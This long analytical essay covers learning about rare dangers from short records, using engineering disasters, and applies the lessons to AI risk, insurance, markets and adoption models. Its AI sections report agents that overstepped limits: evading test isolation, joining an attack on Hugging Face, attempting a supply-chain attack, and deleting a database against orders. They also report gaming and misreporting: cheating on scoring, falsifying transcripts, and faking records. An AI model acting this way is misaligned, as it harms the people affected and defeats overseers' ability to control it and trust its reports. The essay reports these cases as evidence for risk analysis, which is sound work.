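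Designers of suspension bridges came to neglect wind. Several bridges had failed in the wind since 1818, so in the 1850s engineers such as John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, stiffened bridge decks with trusses and extra ties. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers hardly thought about wind-driven movement, and they began to leave out the stiffening to make bridges cheaper and more elegant.

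Leon Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington state, took this further than any other bridge. Its main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. Other new suspension bridges had already swayed in the wind, and the movement of the Thousand Islands Bridge was potentially destructive. Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the Tacoma design for a federal lender in 1938, recommended a wider deck. The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

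The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had cost about $6 million, and its replacement, which had stiffening trusses, did not open until 1950. New York also added trusses to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which had a similarly slender deck. These costs were small compared with those of CFCs or asbestos, partly because the Tacoma bridge failed so soon and so visibly. If the flaw had taken 40 years to appear, engineers might have built dozens of similar bridges first.

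Each suspension bridge that stood without trouble was evidence only about bridges of similar proportions, though it seemed to support the design method as a whole. More such bridges would not have shown whether the method was safe for other proportions. The CDO analysts relied on past data in the same way when they applied correlations from years of rising house prices to a national fall in prices. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 airliner was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version had key differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

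The five failures came about 30 years apart, and Sibly and Walker suggested that this might be how long it takes engineers to lose touch with an earlier generation's reasoning. If so, the engineers resembled the bankers of the 1970s, who had replaced those who remembered the 1930s. But Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion, and five failures chosen from 143 accidents could look regular by chance.

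The cycle's later record is also unimpressive. In American Scientist, the engineer Henry Petroski speculated that the next dramatic failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, but none collapsed. Petroski now counts London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed when people walked on it in 2000, and leaves out the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis highway bridge because it had a different kind of cause. This freedom to choose which failures count makes the theory very hard to refute. The finding about designs that go beyond the evidence for them does not depend on the theory.

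### How near misses came to look like safety

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The evening before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing. The forecast was about 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. NASA managers resisted the warning, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

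When the managers discussed temperature, they compared only the seven flights on which O-rings in these joints had suffered damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The two with the most damage were the coldest and the warmest, so temperature did not seem to matter. But the managers had left out 16 flights with no damage, all at 66°F or above. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Of those 23, all four flights below 66°F had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above.

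| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. The split between 63 and 66°F is easier to see in hindsight, but the engineers had raised the question of cold before the launch, so the pattern is not just a product of searching the data afterwards.

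Even the full chart could not show what would happen at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley extended the trend to that temperature and estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, but waiting for a warmer day would have done very little harm. The accident killed seven people and stopped shuttle flights for 32 months, and a replacement shuttle cost about $1.7 billion.

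The managers' comparison does not explain why they had accepted damaged seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 study of the launch Kroll and colleagues draw on, used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. Engineers find an unexpected fault, judge that the safety margin covers it and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they come to expect the fault. They then compare the next fault with the last one instead of with the original design, so they can come to accept increasingly serious faults without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

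Feynman's report describes how, on the 53°F flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three, although any erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint.

A near miss shows both that something went wrong and that it did not end in disaster. The chance of losing a shuttle to a damaged seal is the chance that a seal is damaged multiplied by the chance that the damage leads to a loss. The designers expected the chance of damage to be close to zero, but seals had been damaged on 7 of 23 flights, or 30 percent. The safe returns of those seven flights showed only that the chance of damage leading to a loss was below about 35 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The near misses should therefore have greatly increased the managers' estimate of the danger.

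Normalisation of deviance, unlike disaster myopia, develops when people see trouble repeatedly and become used to it. This happened at NASA, and among aviation officials with the thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport. Guttentag and Herring's bankers, by contrast, became less cautious because they had gone a long time without seeing trouble. Normalisation of deviance also does not require anyone to profit from a risk that others bear, although pressure to keep to a launch schedule probably made it harder to stop at NASA.

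### A tsunami older than the plant's records

Tepco had few near misses at Fukushima to get used to. When it applied to build the Daiichi plant in 1966, it designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at the nearby port of Onahama. The company cut down a bluff more than 30 metres high and put the first four reactors about 10 metres above the sea. The 2011 tsunami reached about 14 to 15 metres. It struck almost exactly 25 years after the Chernobyl accident, as Dorfman, Fucic and Thomas note in *Late lessons from Chernobyl, early warnings from Fukushima*.

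If such a tsunami comes once in 1,000 years, there is a 95 percent chance that 50 years of tide records won't include one. But a chronicle described the tsunami of 869, and from about 1990 geologists found the sand it had carried kilometres inland around Sendai, north of the plant. In 2001, Minoura and colleagues reported three such sand layers from the past 3,000 years and warned that more than 1,100 years had passed since the last one. At one per 1,000 years, the chance of such a tsunami during 40 years of operation is about 4 percent. That is much lower than the one in three implied by Ramseyer's figure of one a century, but still high for a reactor meltdown.

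The plant's original designers did not have the evidence from the sand deposits, so the short record explains their choice fairly well, but it does not explain Tepco's later decisions. Tepco raised its design level to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008, its engineers calculated that an earthquake like those farther north could cause a tsunami 15.7 metres high at the site. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and gave the regulator that estimate only four days before the tsunami.

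The strength of this evidence is still disputed. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the calculation, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the disaster. The model in which people rationally choose not to prepare for rare emergencies might also explain some of the delay.

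The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. Tohoku Electric had considered historical tsunamis and built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea. Luck also played a part, since the ground sank by about a metre and left less than a metre to spare. Tohoku Electric and Tepco had the same historical chronicles, the same national regulator and limited liability, so neither a short record nor limited liability can fully explain Tepco's choice.

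In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion, for compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant. In 2008, it was no longer practical to raise the reactors, but Tepco could still have made the buildings watertight or moved backup generators to higher ground.

### Lock-in and the cost of switching

Technologies often become harder to replace the longer people use them. The European Environment Agency describes this *lock-in* as a tendency for technology to settle into a particular form early, which closes off other options and makes switching more expensive. A technology may become dominant through chance or an early lead rather than because it is better or safer.

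Many US oil refineries used mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, so a substitute for asbestos existed long before the bans. But Gee and Greenberg report that industry cartels worked to hold substitutes back. Asbestos was also very cheap, because its price did not include the cost of the diseases it caused. That low price led builders to use more of it and gave companies less reason to develop alternatives. Building owners now spend billions of dollars a year removing it. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans, where other propellants worked, than in refrigerators designed around them.

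Using several competing technologies limits the damage when one turns out to be harmful. Suppose each of four insulating materials has a 10 percent chance of a hidden harm, unrelated to the others. If one material has the whole market, there is a 10 percent chance that all the insulation in use is harmful. If each has a quarter of the market, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is harmful, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four are.

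The average amount of harmful insulation is the same whether builders all use one material or split the market equally among four. But with four materials, builders will almost always have a safe one that factories already make. And if the harm from each material grows with the square of the amount in use, splitting the market cuts the average harm by three-quarters. However, each material costs more to make on a smaller scale, and people are unlikely to pay more to protect against a danger they have not thought of.

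### Which kind of danger was missing

A danger can be missing from recent data because it is rare, because people have evidence of it but give it too little weight, or because nobody has thought of it. Most of the five cases move from one of these categories to another.

| Case | First clear warning | When decision-makers accepted the danger | Kind of missing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1977 for US spray cans, 1987 internationally | Nobody had thought of it before 1974 |
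| Asbestos | 1898 for lung disease, 1960 for mesothelioma | Partly in 1931, fully in 1998–99 | Lung disease had too little weight. Nobody had thought of mesothelioma before about 1959. |
| Tacoma Narrows | Wind failures from 1818, swaying bridges in the 1930s | After the collapse in 1940 | Engineers once knew it well, then gave it too little weight or left it out |
| Challenger | Seal erosion in 1981 | After the accident in 1986 | Managers knew about it and gave it too little weight |
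| Fukushima | Sand deposits, from about 1990 | After the accident in 2011 | Rare at first, then given too little weight |

The dates for mesothelioma and CFCs come from the European Environment Agency, which classes both as cases of ignorance before those dates. Asbestos shows that a material known to cause one disease, asbestosis, can also cause another that nobody yet knows about. Dust controls strict enough to prevent asbestosis would also have reduced mesothelioma cases, although nobody in 1930 could have given that as a reason for them.

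In all five cases, decision-makers had some warning before they fully accepted the danger. The preface to Harremoës and colleagues' volume concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. That explanation fits asbestos very well but fits Tacoma Narrows badly, since Moisseiff had nothing to gain from the bridge's collapse.

### Technologies that people feared and that proved safe

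People still write about these cases because they all ended badly. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that its 14 cases are all "false negatives", hazards that governments once regarded as harmless. Many of the contributors had taken part in the events. Farman wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and Greenberg had helped set up Britain's first mesothelioma register. They knew their subjects well, but they were unlikely to think the early warnings deserved less attention.

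The volume has no false alarms to compare with these cases, although people had suggested including the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug" in computers. Even Hansen and Tickner's later review would miss many feared technologies that proved safe, because it counted only cases in which a government had acted.

A regulator needs to know how often early warnings turn out to be right, which a collection of disasters can't show because it leaves out the false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and scientists give an early warning about 40 of them and about 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find that 80 percent had an early warning, and may conclude that regulators should always have listened. But of the 230 technologies with a warning, only 40, or 17 percent, are harmful. If a precaution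 would completely prevent the harm, it is worth taking when it costs less than 17 percent of the damage a harmful technology would do. That would justify dust controls in many factories, but not necessarily a ban on every suspect material.

Two warnings from the summer of 1974 turned out differently. A month after Molina and Rowland published their paper on CFCs, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that the resulting organisms might spread disease. Researchers paused the work, and the US government issued strict safety rules in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years as researchers gained experience, and the feared epidemics did not occur. Both warnings rested on theory rather than recorded injuries, so nobody could have used past accidents to predict which fear would come true.

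Lists of disasters also leave out dangers that people prevented. In the early 1970s, the United States banned the use of meat from sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, in human food and animal feed. The agency suggests that this may have helped the country avoid an epidemic of mad cow disease like the one that later struck Britain. If so, the ban saved a great deal of money and perhaps many lives, but these benefits are hard to prove because the epidemic never happened there.

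## What AI's record so far tells investors and governments

AI has a much shorter record than asbestos or suspension bridges. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models (AI systems trained mainly on text) to a wide public, came out in November 2022. Since then, no AI system has caused a societal-scale catastrophe, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines as one with losses above $50 billion. Even if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe had stayed constant, four years without one would only show that the chance was below about 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

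Developers, insurers and governments discuss AI catastrophes openly, so they have more warning than the makers of CFCs had before 1974. But they may not have thought of every harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into three groups, which are those that have happened, those only imagined and those not yet imagined. An estimate based on the record alone covers only the first group, and AI has had no catastrophes so far.

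### Incidents and near misses

Several of the most serious incidents so far involve *AI agents*, systems that make plans and carry them out with little or no human oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents that joined the attack seem to have been looking for clues to how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

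METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. These tools were often unreliable, so the investigators may have missed some of what happened. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last.

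*Updates on AISI's work* reports that in 2026, agents in a routine hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. In an earlier case that Trout and colleagues describe, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up.

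METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks the agents carried out, and the count omits incidents that nobody noticed or reported. Like the shuttle's damaged seals, each incident is evidence that a barrier failed, even though no disaster followed.

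### Why weaker models reveal little about stronger ones

The yearly chance of an AI disaster depends on how much people use AI, how freely they let it act, what it can do and how well its safeguards work, all of which are changing. Suppose that chance starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. The first five years then have a 97 percent chance of passing without a disaster, but the next five have only a 29 percent chance. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.1 percent, the first five years would have a 99.5 percent chance of passing without a disaster. Five years without a disaster therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the danger is growing. The doubling is only an assumption, and better safeguards could make the real chance fall.

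When a harmful act takes many steps, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing the act. A model with a 90 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps will complete all of them only 3 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, it will succeed 38 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 72 percent of the time.

The AI Security Institute's hacking tests during 2026 are an example of rapid change. Capturing The Last Ones, one of its simulated company networks, takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, while the next best model completed 16 steps on average. By December, the institute had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and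 no deliberately planted way in.

| Date of report | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Failed |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Both of the above | First model to complete both |
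| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (better defended) | Failed every attempt |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in every completed run |

The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the December results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate on this test above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. A forecast for OpenAI's next models based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been badly wrong.

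The July attack is no better a guide to the newer models. OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, was not involved, and that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released version could not necessarily break into a real company. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

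The institute had underestimated how quickly AI's hacking ability was growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The next models also exceeded the trend estimated in February.

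### The case that gradual deployment has worked

Releasing AI in stages has taught developers a lot without a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues estimate that building a system, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. Successive models have also scored better on tests of honesty and harmlessness. When Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system, it restricted access at first so that defenders could fix those flaws.

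Several harms that people warned about have also not appeared so far. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans.

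These are good reasons to doubt anyone who predicts disaster from each new model, but they are weaker evidence about models with abilities that earlier ones lacked. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so a warning that AI would soon take over company networks might have looked like another false alarm.

Learning from use also works only if developers learn faster than the danger grows. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it more than triples during one eight-month cycle. Some harms, like mesothelioma, take far longer than eight months to appear, and gradual deployment would give no early warning of them.

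### Fewer incidents per use, but larger possible losses

Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a strong reason to track incidents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, combined public data into one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over the two years, but total incidents roughly quadrupled.

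Part of the fall may be due to users learning where AI works reliably, rather than to safer models. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions, and that the incident index combines very different kinds of event. The company also publishes a safety standard for AI agents, so it benefits if insurers see the risk as serious but manageable.

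The largest losses seem to be growing. In a 2022 case, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false claims in Google's AI search results. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

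A larger record loss does not prove that the average incident has become more dangerous. With four times as many incidents, we would expect the worst one to be worse even if nothing else changed. For example, if losses above $10 million are ten times as rare as losses above $1 million, and so on up the scale, quadrupling the number of incidents also quadruples the typical largest loss. Models' capabilities are better evidence of rising severity, since a chatbot that only answers questions cannot delete a database.

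Rare losses can outweigh everything in the claims data. Suppose ordinary AI claims rise from $10 million to $40 million a year as incidents quadruple. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss would add an average of $100 million a year, but there is a 97 percent chance that three years of data would not include such a loss.

Insurers also worry that many customers could claim at once, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use. A fault in one shared model could hit thousands of policyholders together, much as the fall in house prices hit the BBB tranches in CDOs. Years without such a fault would not show how large the combined loss could be.

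### What insurers exclude and charge

Insurers have not yet priced most of this risk. In March 2026, more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI, such as cyber and professional liability. They are now starting to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for them. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms.

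A few insurers sell dedicated AI policies that pay up to $50 million, but the largest users will need 10 to 100 times as much coverage. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow in what they cover. They propose basing premiums on the cost of an incident, its probability per use and the amount of use, adjusted for the type of system, the industry and the risk of many claims at once.

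The chance of a claim is the hardest part of pricing AI insurance to estimate. Suppose a policy pays either $50 million or nothing, and the insurer wants 20 percent of the premium as profit. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1 percent, the premium is $625,000. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 0.2 and 5 percent, the right premium could be from $125,000 to about $3.1 million. In a Geneva Association survey, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10 percent more for dedicated AI cover, though that may not be enough.

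Insurers can exclude a risk without expecting a disaster. North American insurers refused to cover asbestos workers in 1918 because they had seen the disease, whereas AI insurers are excluding a risk they cannot yet estimate. Many underwriters are not especially worried about AI. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, however, only one in five businesses reported mature oversight of AI agents.

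### Wasted money and early dependence

Investors who warn of over-investment in AI usually mean that companies are spending money they will not earn back. A society can also over-invest by coming to depend on AI before anyone knows its harms, as builders did with asbestos. Such harm can occur without financial losses, and vice versa, so a very profitable AI service can still be a mistake for society if other people bear the damage.

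Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

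These commitments mainly affect whether investors will get their money back. They are only indirect evidence of dependence, since a half-empty data centre costs as much to build as a busy one. But a company that must pay for computing capacity for decades has a reason to keep selling it after a harm becomes known, just as the owner of a finished factory has a reason to keep running it.

Figures on use are better evidence of dependence. Business spending on the most advanced AI models more than quadrupled in 2025, although about 60 percent of business leaders in one survey said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars in lost output, because insurers withdraw and businesses stop using AI. They compare this with the collapse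 of terrorism insurance after September 11, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened.

### Do markets expect transformative AI?

*Transformative AI* is AI that could change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post, which they later developed into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect such AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher inflation-adjusted rates to attract lenders.

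In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + γg + δ, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly chance that AI kills everyone, which would make savings worthless. With ρ at 1 percent, g at 2 percent, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. Either expected growth of 10 percent or a yearly extinction risk of 8 percent would alone raise it to 11 percent.

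When Chow and colleagues wrote, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Low rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect either outcome, but poor evidence about a tail risk. In this model, a 50 percent chance of extinction within 30 years adds about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly return that investors demand on a 30-year bond. A 10 percent chance adds only about 0.35 points, and changes in government borrowing could easily hide an effect that small.

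The link between growth and interest rates may also be less simple than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth is not a single thing. For example, people who expect AI to produce medical treatments that nobody can buy today may save more to pay for them, which would lower interest rates.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields moved around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading developers released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the paper's model, this means a typical release led investors to expect slower growth, to see less chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The extreme outcome could be extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter, and bond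 prices cannot be used to tell which. A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, reports that the movements were concentrated in long-term bonds.

Fifteen dates is a small sample, and other news may have moved yields at the same time. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.12 points, all 15 would have lowered them by 1.8 points. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose over those two years, so any such effect either faded or was smaller than other influences.

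*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a different interpretation of the same pattern. It finds that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over 15 days around 17 events, and suggests that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. In 2026, long-term yields were rising along with AI share prices. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets might be responding to companies' huge planned spending on AI, though inflation from higher oil prices also played a part. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates whether or not the investment pays off, so higher yields would not show that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve officials have also debated how AI will affect interest rates.

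High prices for AI shares are just as hard to interpret. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy them as insurance against AI taking their income. In the model's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, leaving it 25 percent worse off. If such an advance has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI shares have roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen acknowledges in the preface that one proposition, not the one about share prices, is wrong as stated.

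A risk of extinction narrows this gap in the model, because AI shares are no use to investors who do not survive. The same problem limits what anyone can learn from markets about the worst outcomes. John Paulson could profit from the housing crash because the sellers of his insurance were still around to pay him, but nobody could collect on a bet that AI would kill everyone.

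## How much caution economic models support for transformative AI

AI's short record and market prices are not enough to determine how dangerous AI will become, so several economists have worked out how cautious society should be given a particular belief about the danger. Their answers range from adopting AI faster to never building transformative AI. The answers differ mainly because the economists make different assumptions about whether society can give up AI after a disaster, how people discover its harms, and how much people could lose.

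### When a risky technology is worth adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually happen, and from then on the technology does more damage than its output is worth. Every sector using it would then switch back if it could, but some can't. The paper gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

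Before any disaster, a planner who cares about the average outcome should use the new technology in a sector if

α × Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The probability that the new technology is dangerous is μ, its hazard rate if it is dangerous is λ, and the chance that the sector can't switch back is η. Damage per unit of quality is δ, and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less later output counts.

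The left side is the extra output from a year of using the new technology. The right side is the chance that a disaster will trap the sector that year, multiplied by what the sector would then lose.

Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year and grows by 2 percent, while the new one produces 1.1 and grows by 3 percent. The discount rate is 5 percent, λ is 0.05, half of sectors would be trapped, and damage is twice the new technology's output.

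- Adopting the new technology gains 0.1 a year.
- A trapped sector loses the old technology's output, worth 1/0.03 = 33.3 today. It also suffers damage of 2.2 a year while producing only 1.1, a net loss worth 1.1/0.02 = 55. The total is 88.3.
- The chance of being trapped this year is μ × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025μ.

Adoption is therefore worthwhile only if 0.1 is more than 0.025μ × 88.3, so μ must be below about 4.5 percent. If the new technology grows by 4 percent instead, the net loss of 55 doubles to 110 and the threshold falls to about 2.8 percent. A faster-improving technology warrants more caution here because the damage grows along with its abilities. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) specify that this holds when the damage is large.

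These thresholds apply while the new technology is 10 percent better than the old one. As its lead grows, waiting gives up more of its benefits, and the threshold rises. Suppose a planner starts with a 20 percent belief that the technology is dangerous and correctly lowers it after each year without a disaster. If the technology grows by 3 percent, the planner should adopt it after about 14 years, when it is 27 percent better and the threshold is 11 percent. At 4 percent growth the wait is about 15 years, so faster growth barely changes the adoption date in this example.

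Acemoglu and Lensman's own illustration has longer delays. If damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 percent. They use a discount rate of 4 percent, which gives a lot of weight to distant losses. In the example above, a discount rate of 8 percent instead of 5 would raise the first threshold from 4.5 to about 10 percent.

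### What forgetting does to the decision

Disaster myopia makes the belief in danger fall too fast. A regulator who also starts at 20 percent but halves the estimate every five years would approve the technology after about 7 years instead of 14. At that point, a careful learner would still put the chance of danger at 15 percent, and the expected yearly loss from adoption would be almost twice the gain. A regulator who neglects the danger sets μ at zero and approves any technology that is even slightly better than the old one.

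An early launch does not show whether a firm has forgotten the danger or has bad incentives because it expects others to bear some of the damage. A firm that knows the odds but expects to bear only half of the damage would adopt once its belief in the danger fell below 12 percent, instead of 4.5 percent. Allowing for the growing lead, that would happen after about four years.

### If the danger grows with the technology

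A constant hazard rate is a poor assumption for AI, whose abilities are changing quickly. The adoption rule depends on the overall chance of a disaster this year, which is μ multiplied by λ. If λ is constant, this chance falls in every year without a disaster because μ falls. If λ rises, the chance can rise even as μ falls and people correctly become more confident that the technology is safe.

Suppose the hazard rate of a dangerous technology starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every five years, with everything else as in the 3 percent growth example.

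| Year | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Hazard rate if it is | Overall yearly hazard | Highest hazard at which adoption pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 17% | 4% | 0.67% | 0.46% |
| 20 | 8% | 16% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 64% | 0.17% | 0.90% |

Under the rule, the sector now uses the technology for about three years, stops, and resumes around year 25. A regulator who assumed that the hazard rate would stay at 1 percent would approve the technology immediately and never see a reason to stop using it. After ten quiet years, that regulator would estimate the overall hazard at 0.18 percent, when it was actually 0.67 percent.

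In the model, a sector can drop the technology at no cost until the disaster happens. Few real industries could do that after three years of building their work around it. If dependence builds up before the disaster, the planner has a reason not to adopt the technology even when the current hazard is low.

Going slower does not necessarily reduce the danger either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends only on how far the developer goes. Suppose operation adds 0.005 to the total hazard each month and a planned advance adds 0.2. Over 18 months the total is 0.29, which gives a 25 percent chance of disaster (1 − e^(−0.29)). Spreading the same advance over 36 months raises the total to 0.38 and the chance to 32 percent. If researchers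 used the extra time to halve both dangers, the chance would fall to 17 percent.

Delay therefore helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The figures in Gan's own scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example has a 75 percent chance of humans losing control of AI during an 18-month race at full speed. In one plan, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half, and can devote the rest to safety.

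If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay, the chance of losing control falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers are judgments rather than measurements, but they show why two people who agree about the danger can disagree about a pause.

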